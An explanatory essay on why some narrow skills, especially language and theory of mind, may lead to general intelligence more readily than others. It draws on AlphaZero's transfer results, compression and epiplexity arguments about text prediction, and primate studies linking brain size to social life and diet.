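# Why some narrow skills, such as language and theory of mind, lead to general intelligence more readily than others

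## What the question asks and how it arose

A narrow competence is skill at one kind of task, such as chess, arithmetic or reading other people's beliefs. General competence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including ones the learner never trained for. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long suspected that some narrow competences lead to general competence more readily than others. Language is the usual candidate. A child who learns to talk can then learn a great deal else by listening and asking, whereas learning chess mostly teaches a child chess. People also often name theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, and to predict their actions from it.

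### Terms

Researchers usually study this question by training a learner in one domain (the source domain) and looking for a benefit in another (the target domain). Near transfer is a benefit to tasks that resemble the trained one, as when a chess player picks up shogi (Japanese chess) quickly. Far transfer is a benefit to tasks that do not resemble it, such as the better marks in mathematics that some schools hope for from chess lessons. A bridge domain is a source domain whose mastery makes many dissimilar target domains easier.

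Nobody has a scale for measuring how much more closely chess resembles shogi than algebra. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality either. "Near" and "far" are therefore judgements, and an apparent case of far transfer may look nearer once someone works out what the two tasks share.

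Psychologists commonly test theory of mind with a false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who answers "in the box" has only reported where the marble is. To answer "in the basket" for the right reason, the child has to predict Sally's action from a belief the child knows is false.

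The general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, after noticing that pupils who did well in French tended to do well in English and mathematics. A general factor shows that abilities vary together within a group, but it does not establish whether training one ability would raise the others. Arm length and leg length also correlate across people, even though lengthening a person's arm would not lengthen their legs.

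Researchers must also choose what to count as breadth. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at given tasks from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for that efficiency. He argues that an experimenter can produce any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the resulting score is a poor guide to how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. On this view, a long list of skills is weak evidence of general competence if the builders trained the system for every item on the list.

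### How a language model learns

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, and its value depends on the stage of training at which an ability appeared. Pretraining comes first and is usually by far the largest stage. Developers collect an enormous body of text, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training in, for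 example, answering questions helpfully.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good replies, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict the tokens of those replies. The penalty works as it did in pretraining, but there is far less training material, and it consists of examples of the behaviour that the developers want the model to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating a given answer. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. With verifiable rewards, a program determines the score by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are easy to check automatically. After training a model on these subjects, researchers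 can look for gains in others. If they find a gain, the model may have acquired something new, or the training may have been elicitation, which makes a model show an ability it already had.

### Transfer, containment and access

A narrow skill could lead to general intelligence in at least three ways, and people who disagree about language or chess often have different ways in mind.

In transfer, a learner reuses in the target domain something it learned in the source domain. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* gives the example of Alice, who moves to a new town and memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, and Beth, who studies a map. Both can get to the hardware store, and Alice may well get there faster. But Beth can also drive to places she has never visited and avoid rush-hour traffic, and she would have a head start if someone asked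 her to lay out the streets of another town. Alice and Beth have the same narrow competence, so how much transfers must also depend on what each of them learned in acquiring it.

Containment means that performing the narrow skill well already requires the other skills. For example, to translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, a translator has to choose between *il* and *elle*, since the French word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. English grammar does not settle the choice. The translator needs to know that when one thing is too big to fit inside another, "too big" describes the thing being put in. Other sentences require knowledge of medicine, contract law or cricket. Although translation is a single task, nobody could master it completely without broad knowledge. The claim that a perfect predictor of text would need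 every other ability has the same form.

Access is less direct, because the skill helps by letting its owner learn from other people or build and use tools. Someone who can read can learn to repair a pump from the manual, although reading has nothing to do with pumps. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that humans fly faster than a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and go deeper than a sperm whale, both in vehicles they designed, and it credits the versatility of the human mind. That seems right but incomplete, because no one person designed a submarine from nothing, and the designers had several centuries of written engineering to read.

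Experiments should be able to distinguish these routes. If skills transfer, training in the source domain should raise scores in a target domain that the training material never touched. If the source domain contains the other skills, its tasks exercise them directly, and a learner that stays weak in those skills should eventually stop improving in the source domain too. If the benefit comes through access, it should shrink or disappear when the experimenter takes away the books, the teacher or the computer. Language could plausibly work by all three routes at once, which makes it a promising case but also makes the routes hard to separate. The most obvious route for theory of mind is access, since a pupil who can tell what a teacher means will learn more from the lesson. Chess looks unpromising on all three routes, because its rules fit on a page or two, a perfect player need know nothing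 beyond them, and knowing how to play gives no access to other sources of knowledge.

### Turing's list and the hope for chess

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing considered what a machine without a body could learn first. He listed games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He liked games and cryptography because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, because it is the most human of these activities, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. On this reasoning, language contains abilities that a machine without a body can't acquire. If nobody can master the word "heavy" without having lifted things, for example, a machine with no arms cannot start with language. The forecast was wrong, since models trained on text alone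 now write fluently, but their fluency doesn't settle how much they miss by lacking senses.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs meant to solve problems as people do, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter similarly speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought programs that strong would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

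Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was writing after Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had won a match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Davis could already see that Hofstadter's prediction had failed, because the machine could beat almost anyone at chess but had no general intelligence. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move, and could not explain what checkmate is or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and playing to that weakness. Deep Blue nevertheless beat Kasparov in 1997.

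The design of such programs explains why their skill did not transfer to other tasks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard approach. Programmers and grandmasters choose features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and searches a vast tree of continuations for the line with the best total. A table of weights for pawn structure has no use outside chess, and Deep Blue could not even play checkers.

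*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) reports that most commentators at the time concluded that chess had never required intelligence, since simple search and a massive database had been enough. The paper treats this as moving the goalposts. Chollet has a better explanation of what went wrong. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. Strong play is therefore decent evidence of general ability in a person, but not in a machine that acquired the skill another way. Hofstadter's prediction assumed that general ability had to come first and produce the skill, as it does in people.

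### What carried over in AlphaZero

Deep Blue's knowledge came from human experts, so its failure to generalise might have been a fault of the method and not of chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game for itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program uses both to steer a search through possible continuations, and the search yields a new set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. When a game ends with result z, the training program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

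l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, so the network gradually learns what the search finds. The last term, scaled by c, keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess.

Silver and colleagues ran this algorithm on chess, shogi and Go with the same network architecture and settings, apart from one adjustment to how much the program explored. Training on some 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with the first demonstration that a program could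 be both general and strong.

Silver and colleagues used the same general algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each, starting from random parameters, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess reached its shogi. They did not test whether it could have helped. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports such a test, using networks that were trained in a similar way and could work on boards of different sizes. Some of these networks played a new game well with no further training, especially when they moved from a smaller game to a larger one. Others had an advantage only after more training on the new game, even when the two games differed in more than the size or shape of the board. In some pairings, the earlier training hurt performance, and further training did not undo the harm. Skill at one board game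 can therefore carry over to another, though not reliably. Because the test covered only board games, it provides no evidence that learning chess would help with something like poetry.

### Whether abilities arrive together

By 2018 the question had become one of policy. Dafoe (2018) began the technical part of *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how humanity should manage advanced AI, by asking whether AI might suddenly improve across a broad range of tasks. This could happen if many important tasks require a common capability, so that whoever achieves it gains all of them. His example was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had unlocked image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. This is another general method, like AlphaZero's. Dafoe also described a mechanism that starts from a particular skill. Machines that understood language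 could cheaply turn the internet into large datasets for many purposes. The datasets could improve machines' grasp of how different task domains relate, which would help transfer between them. Better transfer would then improve language understanding. He offered this loop as a possibility and gave no evidence that it was under way.

Dafoe contrasted this with the sceptical view that technology tends to advance gradually, piecemeal and unevenly, in which case some powerful abilities will arrive far ahead of others. The AI of 2018 fitted the sceptical view, since trained systems were superhuman at certain games but could not reliably answer common-sense questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. That evidence is now out of date, because a single language model can answer such questions, translate, write programs and do mathematics. This breadth does not by itself confirm the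 loop, because learning language may have led to the other abilities, or the training text may simply have contained examples of them all.

Whether abilities arrive together or one by one affects what governments and developers can usefully prepare for. Dafoe reasoned that if most of the important ones appear at about the same time, research on their likely order would be largely wasted. If they arrive one by one, the order matters a great deal, and he asked how likely it was that AI capable of wise advice would come before AI capable of a decisive first strike in cyberspace. He also allowed for mixed cases. There might be several kinds of general reasoning, with machines far ahead of people in some and behind in others, and a superb hacking system might be much easier to build than one that reasons broadly.

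The route from a narrow skill to other abilities also affects how easily a developer can limit what a model can do. If skill at writing includes skill at persuasion, a developer cannot easily train a model to write well without also making it persuasive. A developer has more control over an ability that depends on outside tools, because the model has that ability only while it can reach the search engine, database or laboratory software that the ability requires.

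## Arguments from prediction: what a domain forces a learner to learn

People write about nearly everything they do, so a large collection of text contains sums, recipes, court judgments, proofs, quarrels and descriptions of falling objects. To predict the sums more accurately, a language model has to get better at arithmetic. Descriptions of falling objects are easier to predict with some knowledge of physics, and quarrels are easier to predict with some knowledge of what each person believes and wants. According to the containment argument, a model that kept getting better at predicting text would eventually need all the other abilities too.

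### Compression as a test of intelligence

An AI-complete or AI-hard problem is one whose solution would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. The terms are informal versions of a precise idea in computer science, a class of problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, applies the idea only to problems that consist of reading and writing text, and argues that text compression qualifies.

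Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. If a model gives a string of text s the probability P(s), a standard coding method can store s in about log₂ 1/P(s) bits. A string with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a string with probability 1/1024 takes ten, so better predictions make smaller files. The pretraining penalty, −log p, is the same quantity, though researchers usually use the natural logarithm, which gives the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

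Mahoney connects prediction to Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the machine knew how probable every possible string of human writing was, whole conversations included. For any question q, it could work out the probability of each answer a as

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and choose its answer accordingly. Its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, and the judge would have nothing to go on. In an earlier paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney had argued that perfect compression is actually harder than winning the game. A machine can win without matching people exactly if the judge has a poor idea of how people answer.

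The argument covers only what someone could show in a typed conversation. Mahoney leaves out vision and robotics, and he grants that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face by reading. But he thinks people can learn from words anything a judge could test in words, as when a blind person who has heard that the sky is blue gives that answer when asked. The argument is also limited to perfect prediction. A model that never learned arithmetic would still predict most pages of most novels about as well as one that had, so we can't infer from it which abilities an imperfect model will have, or in what order it will acquire them.

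### From memorised sums to arithmetic

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes how training might lead from superficial tricks to real skills. On this account, a large network contains many partial solutions, and training strengthens whichever ones predict the text best. Memorised answers do well early because they are easy to learn. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure, which is enough for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But there are ten billion pairs of numbers below 100,000, too many for the network to store. Once the text contains enough different sums, the simplest model that predicts them all "just is arithmetic", because the general procedure takes less space and makes fewer mistakes than memorisation.

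Gwern argues that predicting text can also teach a network how to learn. Internet text contains a huge variety of small tasks that differ slightly between documents. A network that cannot learn each one separately predicts better if it learns to pick up patterns from what it has just read. GPT-3 could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern thinks its predecessor, GPT-2, was too small to acquire this ability.

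A network learns a skill this way only if it is large enough, trains for long enough, and sees many varied examples of the skill in its training text. Otherwise, as Gwern acknowledges, it may learn only superficial patterns. Gwern was an early advocate of the argument, but he has since written a long essay on why language models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence, which the blogger Sean Goedecke discusses in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*. Gwern therefore does not seem to think that ordinary pretraining has produced all the abilities that the argument predicts.

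### A word that takes reasoning to predict

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the argument with a murder mystery, in an example that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) quote in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a model can predict the name at the point where the book reveals the criminal, it must have worked out who did it from the evidence. Here is a miniature version:

> Only Ames, Burke and Clay had keys to the study. The letter vanished from it after nine o'clock. Ames had left on the eight o'clock train, and Burke spent the whole evening playing cards with the inspector. The thief was therefore ...

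The next word is "Clay". Any of the three names would be grammatical, and simple word counts favour Ames and Burke, who each appear twice. A model that predicts only that a suspect's name comes next might give each name a probability of one third, for a penalty of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A model that uses the facts that a man on a train cannot also be in a study and that an evening with the inspector is an alibi might give Clay a probability of 0.95, for a penalty of only 0.05 nats.

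Reasoning lowered the penalty on one token by 1.05 nats. If the passage ended a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime would lower the average penalty by about 0.00001 nats per token. One published estimate of the penalty that no model could remove is 1.69 nats per token, so the contribution of reasoning is very hard to see in the average.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises an extreme version of this worry as a possibility, without claiming to have shown it. Most of what people mean by general intelligence might lie in the last tiny part of the removable penalty, a difference too small to detect without vastly larger test sets. More data and computing might then eventually produce general intelligence, but only after an absurd number of further increases.

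The problem is probably less serious than averages suggest. Once a model has learned what it can about ordinary words, its remaining errors on them are mostly random, and the adjustments they cause tend to cancel out. Errors that come from a failure to reason push the parameters in more consistent directions, so training can act on them even when they are rare. Wei's slides, *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024), offer a related intuition. He imagines one model that stops improving on a hard token once the token is among its ten best guesses, and another that uses each miss as evidence of something complicated to learn. Neither argument shows how much text or computing the change would take.

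A correct answer does not prove that the model reasoned, either. Clay is the only suspect whose whereabouts the passage leaves out, so a model could succeed by choosing the suspect it gives the least information about. If we add that a maid saw Clay on the stairs at half past nine, this shortcut fails, but the reasoning still works. The containment argument holds only if such shortcuts fail in enough passages.

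*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (Beren, 2025) argues that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people would write, whether or not it is correct. Some people had reasoned that because a perfect predictor would complete "5 + 4 =" with 9, it would also complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution to the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. But nearly everyone who writes "5 + 4 =" knows the answer, and if nobody who writes the sentence about alignment has a solution, the best prediction is another mistaken proposal.

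A predictor can still need abilities that the writer never used. A novelist can choose the murderer before starting to write, but the reader has to infer who it was. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right has to factorise 8633 to predict them.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this effect with tables that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next. A program used these tables to generate sequences of 512 symbols. The researchers then deleted the entries for some symbols and trained a small model to predict each sequence from what was left. The program only had to look up entries, but the model had to estimate the missing ones from the part of the sequence it had already seen. It learned to use the table first and to estimate later, and it ended close to the best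 possible penalty. In a harder experiment, some bits in the starting state of a scrambling process were hidden from the model, and the computing required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Prediction can therefore require an ability that a learner has no practical way to acquire.

### One general method or many narrow ones

A model that learns all the skills that text contains might use one method for all of them or a great many separate methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay, treats these possibilities as two ends of a spectrum. If general intelligence is compact, a single efficient method works across most real-world domains, so someone who gets better at prediction in one domain should get better in many others. If it is an ensemble, no such method exists, and general competence consists of many narrow methods together with some means of choosing,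 combining or inventing them. The only dependable way to get good at predicting the weather would then be to study the weather.

Which domains could lead to general intelligence depends on whether it is a compact method or an ensemble of narrow skills. If a compact method exists, a learner might find it in any domain too hard for narrower methods. AlphaZero is evidence that chess, once a plausible candidate, is not such a domain, because each of its networks became superhuman at one game without becoming good at anything else. A defender of the compact view can reply that chess has a narrow solution, so training did not favour a general one. If general intelligence is an ensemble, the domain has to contain the narrow skills or at least give practice in assembling new ones. Breadth then matters more than difficulty, and text is the obvious candidate because so many skills leave written traces.

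How promising theory of mind looks depends on how broadly one defines it. Predicting what a chemist will say about an explosion requires some chemistry, and predicting every human action would require knowing everything that humans know. Text prediction is part of that larger task, since it consists of predicting what people write. Psychologists' false-belief tasks, such as predicting where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away, measure a far narrower skill, and the containment argument gives no reason to expect that acquiring it would teach a learner much else.

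*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* leans towards the view that human intelligence is an ensemble of specialised parts. Damage to one region of the brain can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. Babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones at six months, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay also gives evidence on the other side, which is that in people born blind, the brain's visual area takes on other work, such as reading braille. All these facts fit a general learning process that builds specialised parts. This resembles Gwern's view, expressed in a 2024 interview, that intelligence is a search over many small programs. If that is right, a good source domain leaves a learner with many parts it can use elsewhere.

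### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the reusable structure in a body of data and leaves out the noise. The usual measures of information do not measure this structure. Entropy, the standard measure since Claude Shannon's work in 1948, is the average number of bits it takes to record the data. Television static has high entropy, yet nobody learns anything from it that helps with another task.

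Their definition starts with a limited observer, one that can run a program for at most T steps. To describe some data X, the observer chooses a program P that gives a probability to every possible version of the data. The description consists of the program, which is |P| bits long, and the data encoded with the program's help, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A longer program can capture more regularities and so shorten the encoded data. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

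|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Epiplexity is the length of this best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average length of the data once encoded with the program, and it measures the part that still looks random to an observer with that much time. For a million fair coin flips, no program gives a shorter encoding on average than storing the outcomes directly, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For a million digits that alternate between zero and one, both are close to zero.

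The more data there is to describe, the longer a program can usefully be. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, also counts the size of the decompression program toward the total. Gwern calculates that a model one terabyte larger that saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would need about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. On one gigabyte, the same saving is little more than a megabyte, so the contest favours small programs that contain very little knowledge.

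The time limit matters just as much, because epiplexity depends on the learner as well as the data. The rules of chess, for example, fit into a few hundred bytes, and with unlimited time a short program could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game. An observer with that much time would find almost no structure in chess beyond its rules. AlphaZero could not search nearly so far, so its networks needed tens of millions of parameters to judge positions.

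### Reading it off a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each one absorbed. Loss is the average penalty, and a loss curve shows how it changes during training. Let P_i be the network at step i, Z_i the data it is about to see, and P_M the finished network. The simpler of their two estimates is

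|P| ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Each term is the extra loss the network incurred because it had not finished learning, and the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 nats to 2 over a million tokens, that area is a triangle of one million nats. The loss never falls on coin flips and falls almost at once on alternating digits, so the area is small in both cases. Finzi and colleagues also tried their measures on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule, and found the most structure in patterns that were complex but partly predictable.

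The area is only a rough estimate of the program's length, not a strict bound, and an inefficient learner would produce a larger area from the same data. In a stricter method, a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, and the researchers add up the difference between the two networks' predictions at each step. This usually gives estimates several times smaller but takes two to ten times as long. The methods mostly gave the same ranking of datasets by how much structure they contained, although Finzi and colleagues warn that the rankings may not always match.

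### Text, chess and images compared

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web text, records of online chess games and small greyscale pictures. They measured five billion tokens of each according to the main text, or one billion according to one caption. A token was one character in the text and chess records, and one pixel in the pictures. The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the computing budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for each kind of data.

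Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. This ordering fits the common experience that pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images. But the ordering depends partly on the encoding, since these networks read each picture one pixel at a time, row by row.

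For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, which are formulas that other researchers had fitted to the losses of many training runs:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. The other constants differ between kinds of data. For a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about the amount of computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, text again had the most structure and images the least.

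With unlimited computing, the estimate becomes simple enough to do by hand. The model can be as large as one likes, so the term containing N disappears. Finzi and colleagues also show that the best number of training tokens then equals the number of tokens to be described, so D can stand for both. The area above the final loss is

S = ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

For text, a fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives β = 0.285, D₀ = 1.49 × 10⁹ tokens and E = 1.69 nats per token. For D = 10¹², the three factors in the formula are about 0.40, 411 and 3.8 × 10⁸, and their product is 6.2 × 10¹⁰ nats, or about 11 gigabytes. The irreducible randomness in the same text is 1.69 × 10¹² nats, so the structure amounts to 3.7% of it. Using the more rounded constants β = 0.28 and D₀^β = 410.7 raises the estimate by more than a tenth, to 7.0 × 10¹⁰ nats, or 4.1% of the randomness.

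The same calculation produces much smaller figures for images and video with Finzi and colleagues' constants. In the rows marked "codes", each token stands for a patch of the image or video and comes from a learned list of patches.

| One trillion tokens of | β | D₀ (tokens) | Structure, S (nats) | S as a share of irreducible randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 × 10⁹ | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7% |
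| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 × 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 0.15% |
| Images, 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | 1.63 × 10⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁹ | 0.29% |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 codes | 0.718 | 1.79 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 0.45% |

Text has about 18 times as much structure per token as raw pixels, but only about six times as much as image codes. Each code covers more of a picture than a pixel does, so part of the gap between text and pixels comes from how researchers divide the data into tokens. All four figures are estimates from loss curves, and the stricter method would probably give lower ones. They also assume that the fitted laws hold well beyond the training runs used to fit them.

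### The same chess games in a harder order

Finzi and colleagues tested whether data with more structure produces better transfer by writing out the same online chess games in two orders. In the moves-first version, the final position followed the list of moves, so a model could find it by playing the moves through. In the position-first version, the model saw the final position and had to predict the moves that led to it. This order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, though the difference vanished at small computing budgets, where the models had probably learned only superficial patterns.

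The researchers then further trained a model of each kind on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine bands, from heavily losing to heavily winning. This transfer is within chess, and the format may explain some of it. The sorting task begins with a written position, as the position-first games do, whereas the moves-first model had only ever seen a position after a list of moves. The puzzles consisted of move sequences, which should have suited the moves-first model, so the position-first model may have an advantage that the puzzle results don't show.

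Finzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary text by reanalysing an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2025). Jiang and colleagues had trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, using a method that favoured whichever kinds of text the model was learning from fastest at each point in training. These models did better on a set of seven tasks, and on two unfamiliar collections of text, than models trained on the usual mixture. The selected data also had higher epiplexity by the loss-curve estimate. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the method already favoured text on which the loss was falling quickly.

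Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. It measures how much structure a model absorbs, regardless of what that structure is about. Chess scored above images in their comparison, but a model could learn a lot about chess openings that is of no use elsewhere. The case for text as a bridge domain therefore depends on the variety of subjects people write about as well as the amount of structure in text, and epiplexity does not measure that variety.

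## Evidence from comparing species

Humans can do many more kinds of things than any other animal, and they are also unusually good at using language and inferring what others think. Biologists cannot rerun evolution to find out whether one of these abilities led to the others, so they compare living species and look for traits that the intelligent ones share. Most of this work concerns social skill, because only humans have full language.

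### Humphrey's ratchet

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noticed that apes reason impressively in laboratories but seem to need little reasoning in the wild. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), he recalls spending two months watching gorillas that had plenty of food, few predators and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Even chimpanzees' tool use seemed to depend more on knowledge than on invention. A researcher who tried to fish for termites with a probe, as chimpanzees do, could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to insert it. He had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee.

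Humphrey proposed that apes need their intelligence mainly to deal with each other. A primate benefits from keeping its group together, partly because the young learn from their elders there, but it also benefits from outmanoeuvring the other members. He compared this to chess, in which a player has to think ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. If animals that outwit their fellows have more offspring, whatever part of that ability is heritable will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this process an evolutionary "ratchet". It does not apply to fishing for termites, because a mound does not become harder to fish as chimpanzees get better at it.

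Although the problem has no fixed level of difficulty, Humphrey thought that the process would eventually stop because social life takes time. An animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as efficient in the afternoon. Chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and he guessed that they could not spare the time.

### From social skill to general ability

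This ratchet explains why animals might become better at social life, but not why they would become better at anything else. Humphrey believed that essentially the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science, but that claim needs further argument.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, argue that when a problem recurs in a predictable form, natural selection should favour a dedicated mechanism, or module, that solves it quickly and reliably. For example, a species that stores food may evolve a very good memory for places without becoming cleverer in other ways. General ability takes longer to become useful, because the animal must learn each solution, and it may need more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. It should therefore evolve mainly where problems are unpredictable. Rivals that learn are unpredictable, because a fixed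 trick for deceiving them stops working once they have seen through it.

However, unpredictable rivals may only require flexibility in dealing with rivals. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always equally good, yet its networks learned only board games. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) points out that the social intelligence hypothesis assumes that cognitive skills are linked in one broad intelligence. If they are not, competition between rivals could produce an excellent social module without improving the rest of the mind.

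Humphrey suggested that social thinking might spread to other subjects, sometimes with bad results. He thought that a gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is treating the roulette wheel like a person who will eventually give in. But he speculated that farming began as a lucky misuse of social intelligence, because a gardener and a plant respond to each other somewhat as two people do. These examples suggest that people apply social reasoning widely, but they don't show that it makes people generally competent.

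### Group size and diet

Humphrey's hypothesis predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. He acknowledged that wolves might be less intelligent than their social lives implied and orang-utans more intelligent, and that there were no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence. Robin Dunbar, an anthropologist, later used a species' average group size to represent social complexity and its neocortex ratio to represent intelligence. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In 1992 he found that the ratio rose with group size across 38 genera of primates. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, an account by one of the researchers who later challenged this work, adds that the ratio was unrelated to the amount of fruit in the diet.

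Larger groups contain many more relationships. A group of 5 has 10 possible pairs, and a group of 50 has 1,225. But an animal may not keep track of every pair. *How can we use social network analysis* (2025) says that researchers still do not adequately understand why larger groups are more socially complex.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, reached a different conclusion. They found that diet predicted brain size but social measures, which included group size, social system and mating system, did not. They examined more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They sorted the species into leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters, species that ate both, and omnivores that also ate animal protein. Fruit-eaters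 had larger brains than leaf-eaters. The analysis adjusted for body size and for shared ancestry, since closely related species may have inherited similar brains from the same ancestor.

Fruit is harder to find than leaves, so fruit-eaters may have needed better memories. But *Whatever you want* (2019) also describes the opposite possibility, that brains grew for some other reason and then required a richer diet. A third explanation is that leaf-eaters evolved large digestive systems, which left less energy for the brain.

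*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier analyses had used an unsuitable model of evolution, which in effect assumed that a species adapts instantly when its diet or social life changes. The paper's own model, applied to 128 species, allowed brain size to lag behind these changes. Body mass alone explained 80% of the variation in brain size. Adding diet, mating system and group size raised this to 87%, so these factors accounted for about a third of the remaining variation.

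Mating system had a large effect. In some species, each male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart, while in others males and females live in groups and both have several mates. Among species that did not live mainly on leaves, a change from the first system to the second was associated in the model with a threefold increase in relative brain size over the 73 million years of the family tree. But one such change happened near the origin of monkeys and apes, and anything else that changed on that branch could have contributed. The effect of eating leaves was also uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate in one comparison and larger in another. Group size, Dunbar's original measure, had a slightly negative effect, which probably came from lemurs and their relatives.

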